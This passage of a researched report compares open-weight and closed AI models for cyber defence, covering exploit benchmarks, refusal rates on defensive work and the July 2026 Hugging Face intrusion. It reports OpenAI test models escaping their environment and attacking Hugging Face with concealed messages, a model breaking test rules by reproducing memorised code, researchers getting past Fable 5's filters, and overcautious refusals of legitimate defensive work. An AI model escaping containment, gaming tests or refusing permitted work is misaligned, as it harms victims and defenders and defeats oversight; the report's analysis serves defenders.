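The two software tests may matter just as much to defenders, because someone has to fix the flaws a model finds. GLM-5.2 was fairly close to GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs in public projects, but far behind on CAISI's private test of rewriting software tools. The private test may be harder, or the models may have been trained on more of the public problems. In the second case, the public test would be a poor guide to how well they repair unpublished code, such as a hospital's.

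CAISI tested the closed models with their filters off, so the table overstates what an ordinary customer gets from them. It better reflects what a vetted defender could get.

An average score can also hide a complete inability to do the hardest step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint test in July of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. But Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it for 20 on average. Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can run any program on the target. A security team that needs proof of how dangerous a flaw is may therefore get nothing useful from a model with a respectable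 average.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. A defender who can run several attempts, and can tell which one succeeded, loses less by using Kimi K3 than one would expect from the averages.

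Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as the previous model, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic's tests also found it strong at building complete exploits. Yet CAISI still estimated the lag at about four months, because closed frontier models had improved too. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, as The Straits Times reports.

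### Why the estimates differ

The lags range from four to seven months, partly because the tests used different tasks. AISI found a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on its long network attack, and the DeepSeek model Vals tested fell further behind in the harder scenario. If this pattern holds, an open model will do nearly as well as a closed one on a short, well-defined job but fall further behind on a job that takes hours and has many dependent steps.

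Researchers also disagree about whether open models lag further behind in cyber work than in general capability. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026, which is less than the lag it finds in cyber work. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The model matched the six-months-older GPT-5.2 in overall capability, but matched a model only four months older in cyber work. The two organisations used different benchmarks and compared different open models, so they may both be right. But their disagreement makes it hard to treat a difference of a month or two as meaningful.

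The number of tokens a model may use also affects its results, sometimes a great deal. Lyptus Research measured the length of task, in human working time, that models could handle. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. An evaluator who sets a low limit may be comparing how efficiently models use tokens as much as how capable they are.

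The results also depend on how well the testers ran the open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best from them and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI ran a compressed form of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. Z.ai appears to use the same compressed form for its customers. A small organisation without that expertise might get worse performance from the same weights.

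A model's memory can also inflate its test results. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite explicit instructions not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules of the test. A test that counts only correct answers would overstate the model's ability to find flaws in code it has never seen, an ability that a company needs if its software is private.

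### Tests closer to defence

Two security companies tested GLM-5.2 on work more like their customers' own. Semgrep tested how well it found vulnerabilities, and Graphistry tested how well it investigated incidents. Both found it on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results don't necessarily contradict the measured lag, because models of different ability can score the same on a job that is easy enough for all of them. A defender whose daily work consists of such jobs may lose very little by using a model that is four months behind.

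Graphistry's researchers also suggested Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai didn't reply to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, open models are keeping up partly by learning from closed ones, and they could fall further behind if the developers of closed models found a way to stop the copying.

Aisle, the company that combines open and closed models, tested open models on flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. Using known flaws makes the job easier. If the tester supplies the right piece of code, the model only has to recognise what is wrong with it, whereas Mythos Preview had to search a large program without knowing whether it contained a flaw. A harness can do part of that searching, and the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo has found that a good one closes most of the gap between models. If so, a defender with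 a good harness needs a frontier model much less. But someone still has to build the harness, and the defenders with the least access to closed models often have the least engineering help.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala et al., 2026) is the most detailed comparison of open and closed models on a defensive job. It covers 19 open and 7 closed models, tested on writing detection rules, which tell a company's log system when to raise an alarm. In each of the 50 tasks, the model had to read a report about an attack, work out which logs would have recorded it, search those logs and submit a rule. The final rule counted for 65% of the score.

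The best open models matched the best closed ones. GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, scored 0.74 out of 1 on 50 tasks, at a total cost of about $2. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. Garg and colleagues claim only a tie, because another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.68, and so did Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's weights would take up about 27 gigabytes, compared with 753 for GLM-5.2. A council or small firm that wants to keep its logs in the building could plausibly run a model that small.

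The results depended on a message limit that has little to do with security. The benchmark originally stopped each model after 70 messages and scored unfinished tasks as zero, even if the model had done some steps correctly. The open model DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks. When Garg and colleagues relaxed the limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. A defender writing a rule for next week's attacks can usually wait for a few more messages, so the relaxed limit seems the fairer test.

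None of the seven closed models was Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so the tie doesn't extend to the strongest closed models. And the leading models tied well short of perfection. Garg and colleagues compared the log entries that each submitted search picked out with the correct ones. They used a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of selected entries that belong to the attack) with recall (the share of the attack's entries that the search finds):

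$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The closed model Grok 4.6 had the best F1, 0.68, and GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.62. A search that returned only attack entries but missed half of them would score 0.67, as would one that found every attack entry along with an equal number of harmless ones. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the benchmark, because Garg and colleagues found that some answer keys didn't match its logs. Even so, a security team would want a person to check these rules before relying on them.

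### Whether cheap computation favours attackers

Users of cheap open models can let them work longer or try again more often. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) come closest to answering whether this helps attackers or defenders more. They gave models the same basic harness for two kinds of work and tracked what each model achieved as spending increased.

The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which the model must recover a hidden string from a system. Each model tried every puzzle three times. The defence test was Boss of the SOC, a training competition named after the security operations centre, the team that watches a company's alarms and investigates them. The models searched the logs of a fictional company after an attack on its website and a ransomware infection, and answered 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points. After a wrong answer,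 a model received a hint and lost points.

Kassianik and colleagues then asked how each model would have scored if they had stopped every attempt at $0.80 instead of letting it run to the end of its budget:

| Model | Attack puzzles solved, $0.80 cap → full budget | Investigation points, $0.80 cap → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |
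| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash gained ten percentage points on attack but nothing on investigation. Kassianik and colleagues also reran its investigations with the budget doubled from $2.10 to $4.20 per question. It made about 500 more tool calls, such as log searches and lookups, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

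Low token prices didn't make the investigations cheap. Opus 4.8 used 603 tool calls and cost about $29 in total, while V4 Flash used 4,450 calls and cost about $44 for a worse result. V4-Pro cost $72. The strongest models searched in the right place early. Kassianik and colleagues think the extra money often went to more searches after a model had already missed the important evidence.

If these results hold generally, a cheap open model of this kind helps an attacker with time to spare more than it helps an incident responder. In the formula from the previous section, extra computation would raise the model's quality *q* for attackers but barely change it for investigators.

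But the evidence for a contrast between open and closed models is weak, because it comes mostly from one open model. The closed Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern, with an even larger gain on attack, while GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. V4-Pro had no chance to gain on attack because its run had a spending cap of only $0.75. The open Kimi K3 did about equally well on both kinds of work, solving 86.3% of the puzzles and earning 87.1% of the investigation points.

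The investigation test itself also has problems. Splunk, a maker of log-analysis software, published the data in 2017, and some models can give the answers from memory. Opus 4.8 scored 50% when Kassianik and colleagues gave it the questions without logs or tools. Its lead over the DeepSeek models may therefore come partly from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% in one set of runs and 78.8% in a later one, after OpenAI had verified the account. Kassianik and colleagues can't say whether the verification, a change to the service or something else caused the drop. The drop is larger than many of the differences between open and closed models.

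The attack scores also mix ability with permission. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the Cybench puzzles because it refused every one of them.

Finally, each investigation stopped after 250 messages, whatever the budget. V4 Flash hit that limit in 8 of 93 attempts with the normal budget and 14 with the doubled one, so some attempts ended before using their full budget. Garg and colleagues had found that the same kind of limit reduced this model's performance at writing detection rules. Extra computation might therefore improve its investigations slightly more than the published result suggests.

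A likely reason for the pattern is that some work is easier to check than other work. A hacker who tries a hundred exploits can see which one worked, so failed attempts waste little besides computation. An investigator with ten plausible accounts of a break-in can't identify the right one as quickly. Some defensive jobs are also easy to check. A crash on a particular input confirms that a flaw is real, and a set of tests can catch many bad patches. For those jobs, defenders could make many inexpensive attempts, much as attackers do. This suggests that low-cost open models favour whoever can check results fastest, which would include maintainers with good automated tests.

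### What benchmark scores leave out

The simulated networks that AISI and CAISI used lack features of real ones. The Last Ones has a route built in for the attacker and no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no built-in route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But Zero Energy also has no security team or real users. The hacking puzzles resemble real work even less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, calls success at them only a proxy for the ability to attack real targets.

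Tests of defence have the same weakness. The logs in Boss of the SOC record an attack that has already ended. In a live break-in, the intruder may delete logs or return through another machine while the investigator is still reading, so an otherwise useful answer may come too late to help.

Few of the tests count false alarms, but a model that raises too many may not be worth using. In an invented example, a program has 50,000 functions, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. One model finds 18 of the flaws but wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions. Another finds only 15 but wrongly flags 0.1%. The first produces about 518 reports and the second about 65. At 20 minutes per report, a maintainer would spend about 173 hours checking the first model's reports and 22 hours checking the second's. A benchmark that counts only the flaws found would rank the first model higher, even though a volunteer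 maintainer would probably have to stop using it.

The cost figures also leave out staff time. Kassianik and colleagues count the price of the model and its paid lookups, but not the log system or the analysts who review the answers. If an analyst earns $60 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $10, far more than the $2.10 budget they allowed for a whole question. A model that saves a few minutes of review may therefore be cheaper overall, even if its tokens cost several times as much.

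Most of the tests also stop before anyone repairs a flaw. A maintainer still has to accept a patch, a supplier has to distribute it, and a hospital has to find a time when it can safely restart its machines. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received into working exploits. To find out how much an open model protects a hospital, researchers would have to follow the hospital's systems for months and count the flaws staff fixed and the hours they spent fixing them.

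## Refusals of defensive work, and the Hugging Face incident

A model with a high benchmark score doesn't help a defender if it refuses the task. Attack logs, malicious code and exploit samples look the same whoever submits them, so a filter often can't distinguish an incident responder from an intruder.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The person asking may own the code or may have just broken into the system that holds it. The paper proposes rating each request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help a defender, how often legitimate users make similar requests and how technically complex it is. A request to decode commands that an intruder has already used would presumably rate well,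 because responders need this constantly and it gives attackers little they don't already have.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers, small AI systems used as filters, to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and sends blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

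Anthropic then tightened the filters further. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the work as routine defence. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and warned that this would interrupt more harmless coding and debugging. Three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had expected such interruptions to become rarer. Anthropic seems to have accepted blocking some defensive work so that it could sell the model again.

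### How often models refuse legitimate requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how often models refuse defensive work. It analyses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 answered the requests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%.

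| Requests | Share counted as refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off insecure settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| All requests to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| All requests to Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |

The open model refused least but still refused some requests, so downloading the weights is not enough to avoid refusals. A defender can, however, train the model further so that it stops refusing.

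Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The words only partly explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests would be refused and measured each attempt by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Predictions based on attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation together had an AUC of 0.572, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning had an AUC of 0.827. Replacing suspicious words may therefore do little to help defenders avoid refusals.

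Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too, as the hacker in Uren's example did. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But models' answers vary between attempts, so some of the requests might also have been accepted if repeated in the same words, and the paper reports no control for this.

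The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, probably comes from only about ten requests. The published percentages fit together exactly if 118 requests contained attack vocabulary, ten of those also claimed authorisation, and the models refused five of the ten.

The overall rate is probably too high as well. The program counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A good answer about a suspicious file might contain either phrase, so this would inflate the malware figure in particular. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the program flagged 50%. We can't scale the other figures down by the same proportion, because the program flagged a far smaller share of the full set, so the 200 answers evidently weren't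 typical.

The zero for log analysis covers only log work that mentions no breach, malware or exploit. The program put each request in the first category that matched, and log analysis was last on its list, so a request to examine the logs of a breach would have counted as incident response. Some of the other requests weren't purely defensive either. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Such a program is legitimate in a competition, but it is also an attack tool.

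Even a modest refusal rate can stop a long job. If a model refuses each request with probability *r*, and refusals are independent, the chance that a job of *n* requests gets through without one is

$$P = (1 - r)^n$$

At a refusal rate of 12.2%, a job of ten requests has only a 27% chance of finishing without a refusal, assuming refusals are independent. In practice they cluster among requests with similar meanings, so some jobs will run without any while others hit one after another. A person can reword a refused request or do that step by hand, but an agent working alone may skip the step, and Campbell and colleagues worry that it could then report the job as complete.

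These models are two years old, and the evidence on current ones is thinner. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. The rate could be that low even if the safeguards interrupted nearly all security work. If 3% of sessions involved security and the safeguards interrupted all of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 4%. CSO reported that when Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the security training organisation SANS Institute, first tried Fable 5, it handed his routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. This was one expert's informal test, but it is consistent with safeguards that rarely trigger overall and often interrupt defenders.

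Claude Opus 4.7 also refused so often that the safety nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The tasks were offensive rather than defensive, so many of the refusals may have been correct. But the difference between the models helps explain what happened at Hugging Face that July.

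### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Much of the industry downloads open models and datasets from Hugging Face's platform. On 16 July 2026, the company first publicly reported an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. It published a longer technical account on 27 July. noze's summary of that account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, dates the agent's first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and its last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

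The agent first took over a code-testing environment on a third party's servers and used it as a base. It then got into Hugging Face with malicious datasets. One method made the company's processing software return its own local files, including passwords and access tokens, and another made the software run the agent's code. On 11 July, a stolen credential gave the agent administrator rights over several groups of internal servers because the account had far too much access. The agent spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to the passages skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

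Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts and credited them in its first account with exposing the attack. According to the later account, several tools had raised alarms during the attack, but the company's systems failed to connect the alarms or give them enough priority.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that a combination of its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking ability with their cyber refusals reduced, and they had escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Hugging Face knew none of this when it began investigating. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI itself made the connection only on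 20 July.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face explaining that it retrieved some of the agent's own logs from the outside base while trying to stop the intrusion. The company reported a total of more than 17,000 events in its first account and about 17,600 in its second. Reconstructing so many actions by hand was impractical, so the investigators wanted AI agents to establish the order of events, identify traces that would reveal the intruder elsewhere, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

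Hugging Face first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. Its July 27 account identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, and complained that their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. If both models' safeguards did this, Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to Opus may not have helped.

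Hugging Face switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the model helped investigators decode the agent's messages. The agent had cut the messages into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. An ordinary search of the logs found some of the stolen secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, and repeating the search with the key found four times as many. An intruder may still be able to use a stolen password that responders miss, although the company had also begun replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

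Hugging Face says that AI agents let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because it ran the model itself, none of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company. Its investigation found that the only customer content the attacking agent had reached was a set of solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. The attacking agent had also read records of search queries.

The company advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

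### How far to trust the account

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in this story. But OpenAI, which has different interests, confirmed the most important fact, that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams connected.

The evidence for the refusals comes mainly from Hugging Face itself. Its first account includes no examples or count of blocked requests. That account refers to several "providers", but the models Hugging Face later named all come from Anthropic, so we shouldn't conclude that every closed model would have refused. Still, given Anthropic's own description of its filters, we might expect them to stop a request to take apart an exploit.

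Hugging Face has also revised parts of its story. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. None of those corrections changes the account of how the investigators used GLM-5.2.

The claim about hours instead of days is the company's estimate, and it compares AI with the usual way of working. A closed model that didn't refuse might have been as fast or faster. The case is evidence that a capable defender couldn't get the closed models it tried to do an important job during an emergency, and found an open one that would. It doesn't show how often this happens, since victims whose closed models worked normally have little reason to publicise that.

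### Competing readings

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a much broader conclusion than his company's disclosure did. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their account during an attack. He argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. The incident supports his point about refusals, but it is weaker evidence that open models are the fastest way to reach everyone, because Hugging Face is an AI company with the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice.

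The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that a closed model had launched the attack, other closed models had failed to help with the defence, and an open model had come to the rescue. He saw this as a reversal of the closed developers' usual story and a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. His point about the defence is fair, but the attacking models were dangerous partly because OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test. Anyone could remove the refusals from an equally capable model if its weights were published, so a critic of open release could also use the attack as a warning.

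David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the safeguards had impaired defence and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This is an argument for looser filters on closed models, though people have quoted it as an argument for open weights. If American developers followed his advice, defenders would need open weights less.

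SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the case when he claims that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He doesn't think developers should release dangerous capabilities openly. His objection doesn't dispute the facts of the incident. GLM-5.2 may well have saved Hugging Face days of work by answering anything it was asked, but it may save criminals days of work in the same way. We can't tell from one successful investigation which effect is larger.

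In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at SANS, sees the incident as a good reason for investigators to have a local model, both for privacy and to avoid refusals and usage limits. But she doesn't think they should use only local models, and recommends choosing whichever tool suits the job. Her course is about local models, so she too has a financial interest in promoting them, which makes her support for also using commercial models more credible.

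### Would better closed access have been enough?

Hugging Face might have avoided the block by arranging trusted access beforehand. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI had its own trusted access scheme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. Hugging Face was a strong candidate for either scheme because so much of the AI industry relies on it. With that access, its analysis would probably not have been blocked, although neither developer promises to remove every limit.

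An attacker can easily claim to have permission, which is some reason for models to ignore such claims. Vetting avoids this problem, but only for organisations that apply in advance, and few organisations expect to have to investigate a break-in soon.

Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have had to send its data to an outside company. It could have reduced the risk by cancelling the stolen credentials before sending the logs, but the logs would still have revealed a good deal about its internal systems. If it had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, before either company knew those models were responsible. That situation is unusual, but any victim who suspects a supplier has the same reason to want tools the supplier doesn't control.

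Developers could also loosen the filters for everyone. Hugging Face said it was passing its experience on to the providers. OpenAI announced that it was giving Hugging Face access to its models and help with them, which fixed the problem for one customer. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology filter so that it interrupts many fewer harmless requests. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its safety margin for cyber work blocks many benign uses it would prefer to allow. It says it can adjust the margin, but responders won't benefit until it narrows it. Still, the biology change shows that closed models' refusal rates can change, so a case for open weights that rests on refusals alone could weaken within months.

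### Whether the job needed a frontier model

GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode the agent's messages and help investigators put thousands of events in order, even though CAISI's tests had shown that it was behind the frontier. The investigation therefore didn't need a frontier open-weight model.

Hugging Face may not have needed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published less than a month before the intrusion. If the attack had come in May, Hugging Face would have had to try an older open model, which might have decoded the messages more slowly, missed some of the stolen credentials or done just as well.

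Smaller organisations may care more about how small a model can be and still do the work. A reader asked under Hugging Face's disclosure whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which has a small fraction of GLM-5.2's parameters, would have been enough for a victim without many AI chips. Another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2, but didn't say whether the smaller model would have been enough. Hugging Face is well placed to test this by giving the same logs to several smaller models and counting how many of the stolen credentials each one finds.

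## Which defenders have had closed frontier models, and when access failed

Like most organisations, Hugging Face hadn't arranged trusted access to closed models when its investigators needed one in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given many more defenders trusted access, so whether a defender can use a closed frontier model depends on the date, the country and the kind of work.

### How vetting works

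OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes two ways to join. Individuals prove their identity through an automated online check, and companies request team access from an OpenAI representative. Both get versions of the ordinary models that interrupt security work less often. Defenders who also prove they work in security can ask for a higher tier.

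In April the highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. Customers could also use it to analyse compiled programs without the source code, which is how analysts usually receive malware. OpenAI warned that it might not offer these models to customers who want it to keep none of their data. It was most concerned about requests that arrive through another company's platform, where it knows less about who is asking and why.

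Anthropic began with a much smaller group, launching Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Other defenders could apply to its Cyber Verification Program, but until October the program loosened safeguards only on Anthropic's weaker models.

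On 6 October 2026 Anthropic added its Mythos models to the scheme and divided it into three tiers, with the terms set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
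| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids, interbank payment systems and similar targets | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Applicants for Defense Access need a paid account and have to describe their security work. An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic won't accept long-lived keys.

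For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for background checks and evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, a tier Anthropic says most infrastructure operators don't need.

Approval comes with conditions. Anthropic keeps users' data by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. In every tier, it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It warns that its models may still refuse some permitted work. It can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

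A volunteer maintainer with a passport and a subscription should find this fairly easy. Defense Access also covers the kind of work Hugging Face's investigators were doing. But the agent that attacked Hugging Face was inside its systems for only about two and a half days. A victim who applied in the first hour of the intrusion and got an answer on schedule would have had the model for only the last half-day of it.

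Firms that investigate break-ins for clients face another delay. Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems. To use Claude on a client's systems, a firm needs separate approval for each service it offers, which takes about a week. Firms can avoid the delay by applying in advance, but a firm that applies only when a client calls will have to start the investigation without Claude.

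### What approval unlocks

Some approved defenders get a model that still refuses most advanced work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes two levels of access, with Daybreak Blue offering the company's mainline models for common defensive work and Daybreak Red offering specialised cyber models for more sensitive and demanding work.

According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing. Defenders who pass vetting for Daybreak Blue get a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that answered 2%, only slightly more than the 1.5% answered by the version on general sale.

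The test requests included building chains of exploits, bypassing login checks and gaining higher system privileges. Blue may well answer many more requests to read logs or explain a suspicious file, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how often it answers defensive requests in general. But a maintainer sometimes has to build an exploit to check whether a reported flaw is real. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

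Red customers don't all get the newest model either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it offered the model first to a limited number of them and added new identity and security checks. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training GPT-6 Astra to find vulnerabilities and check that an attacker could exploit them. BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) reports that it solved 48.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specific flaws, compared with 32.1% for the previous model.

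### How many defenders have access

In April OpenAI said it was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By comparison, about 40 organisations had Mythos in early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only the biggest firms that can pay (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, 2026).

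On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations for Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the newly covered industries. According to OpenAI, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September.

Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were 200,000, Daybreak's 2,000 organisations and workspaces would be 1% of it. This comparison is crude because some of those organisations protect many others. Anthropic estimates that for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These totals don't include how many applicants failed vetting or how long the successful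 ones waited.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both try to reach smaller defenders through products. OpenAI announced more than 35 such products and services in September. Its partner programme gives model access to security suppliers, which work for their customers but don't pass the access on to them. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and get suggested patches.

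Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the reason for this design. A criminal who can talk to a model directly may be able to steer it toward an attack, but has far less opportunity to do so as a customer who only receives patches or alerts.

A tool that returns a list of patches suits a hospital that wants its flaws found and fixed. It suits an incident responder less well, because an investigation often raises questions that the tool's designers didn't anticipate. For example, Hugging Face's investigators had to work out how an intruder had scrambled its messages, and a list of patches would not have helped them do that.

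TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that OpenAI's plan to reach small operators through managed security providers moves much of the responsibility for oversight to those providers. Relying on them also creates a risk, because a criminal who breaks into one provider may reach many of its customers.

The developers' choices also affect competition among security firms. These firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A small firm that does excellent work could lose customers to a less capable competitor with better access.

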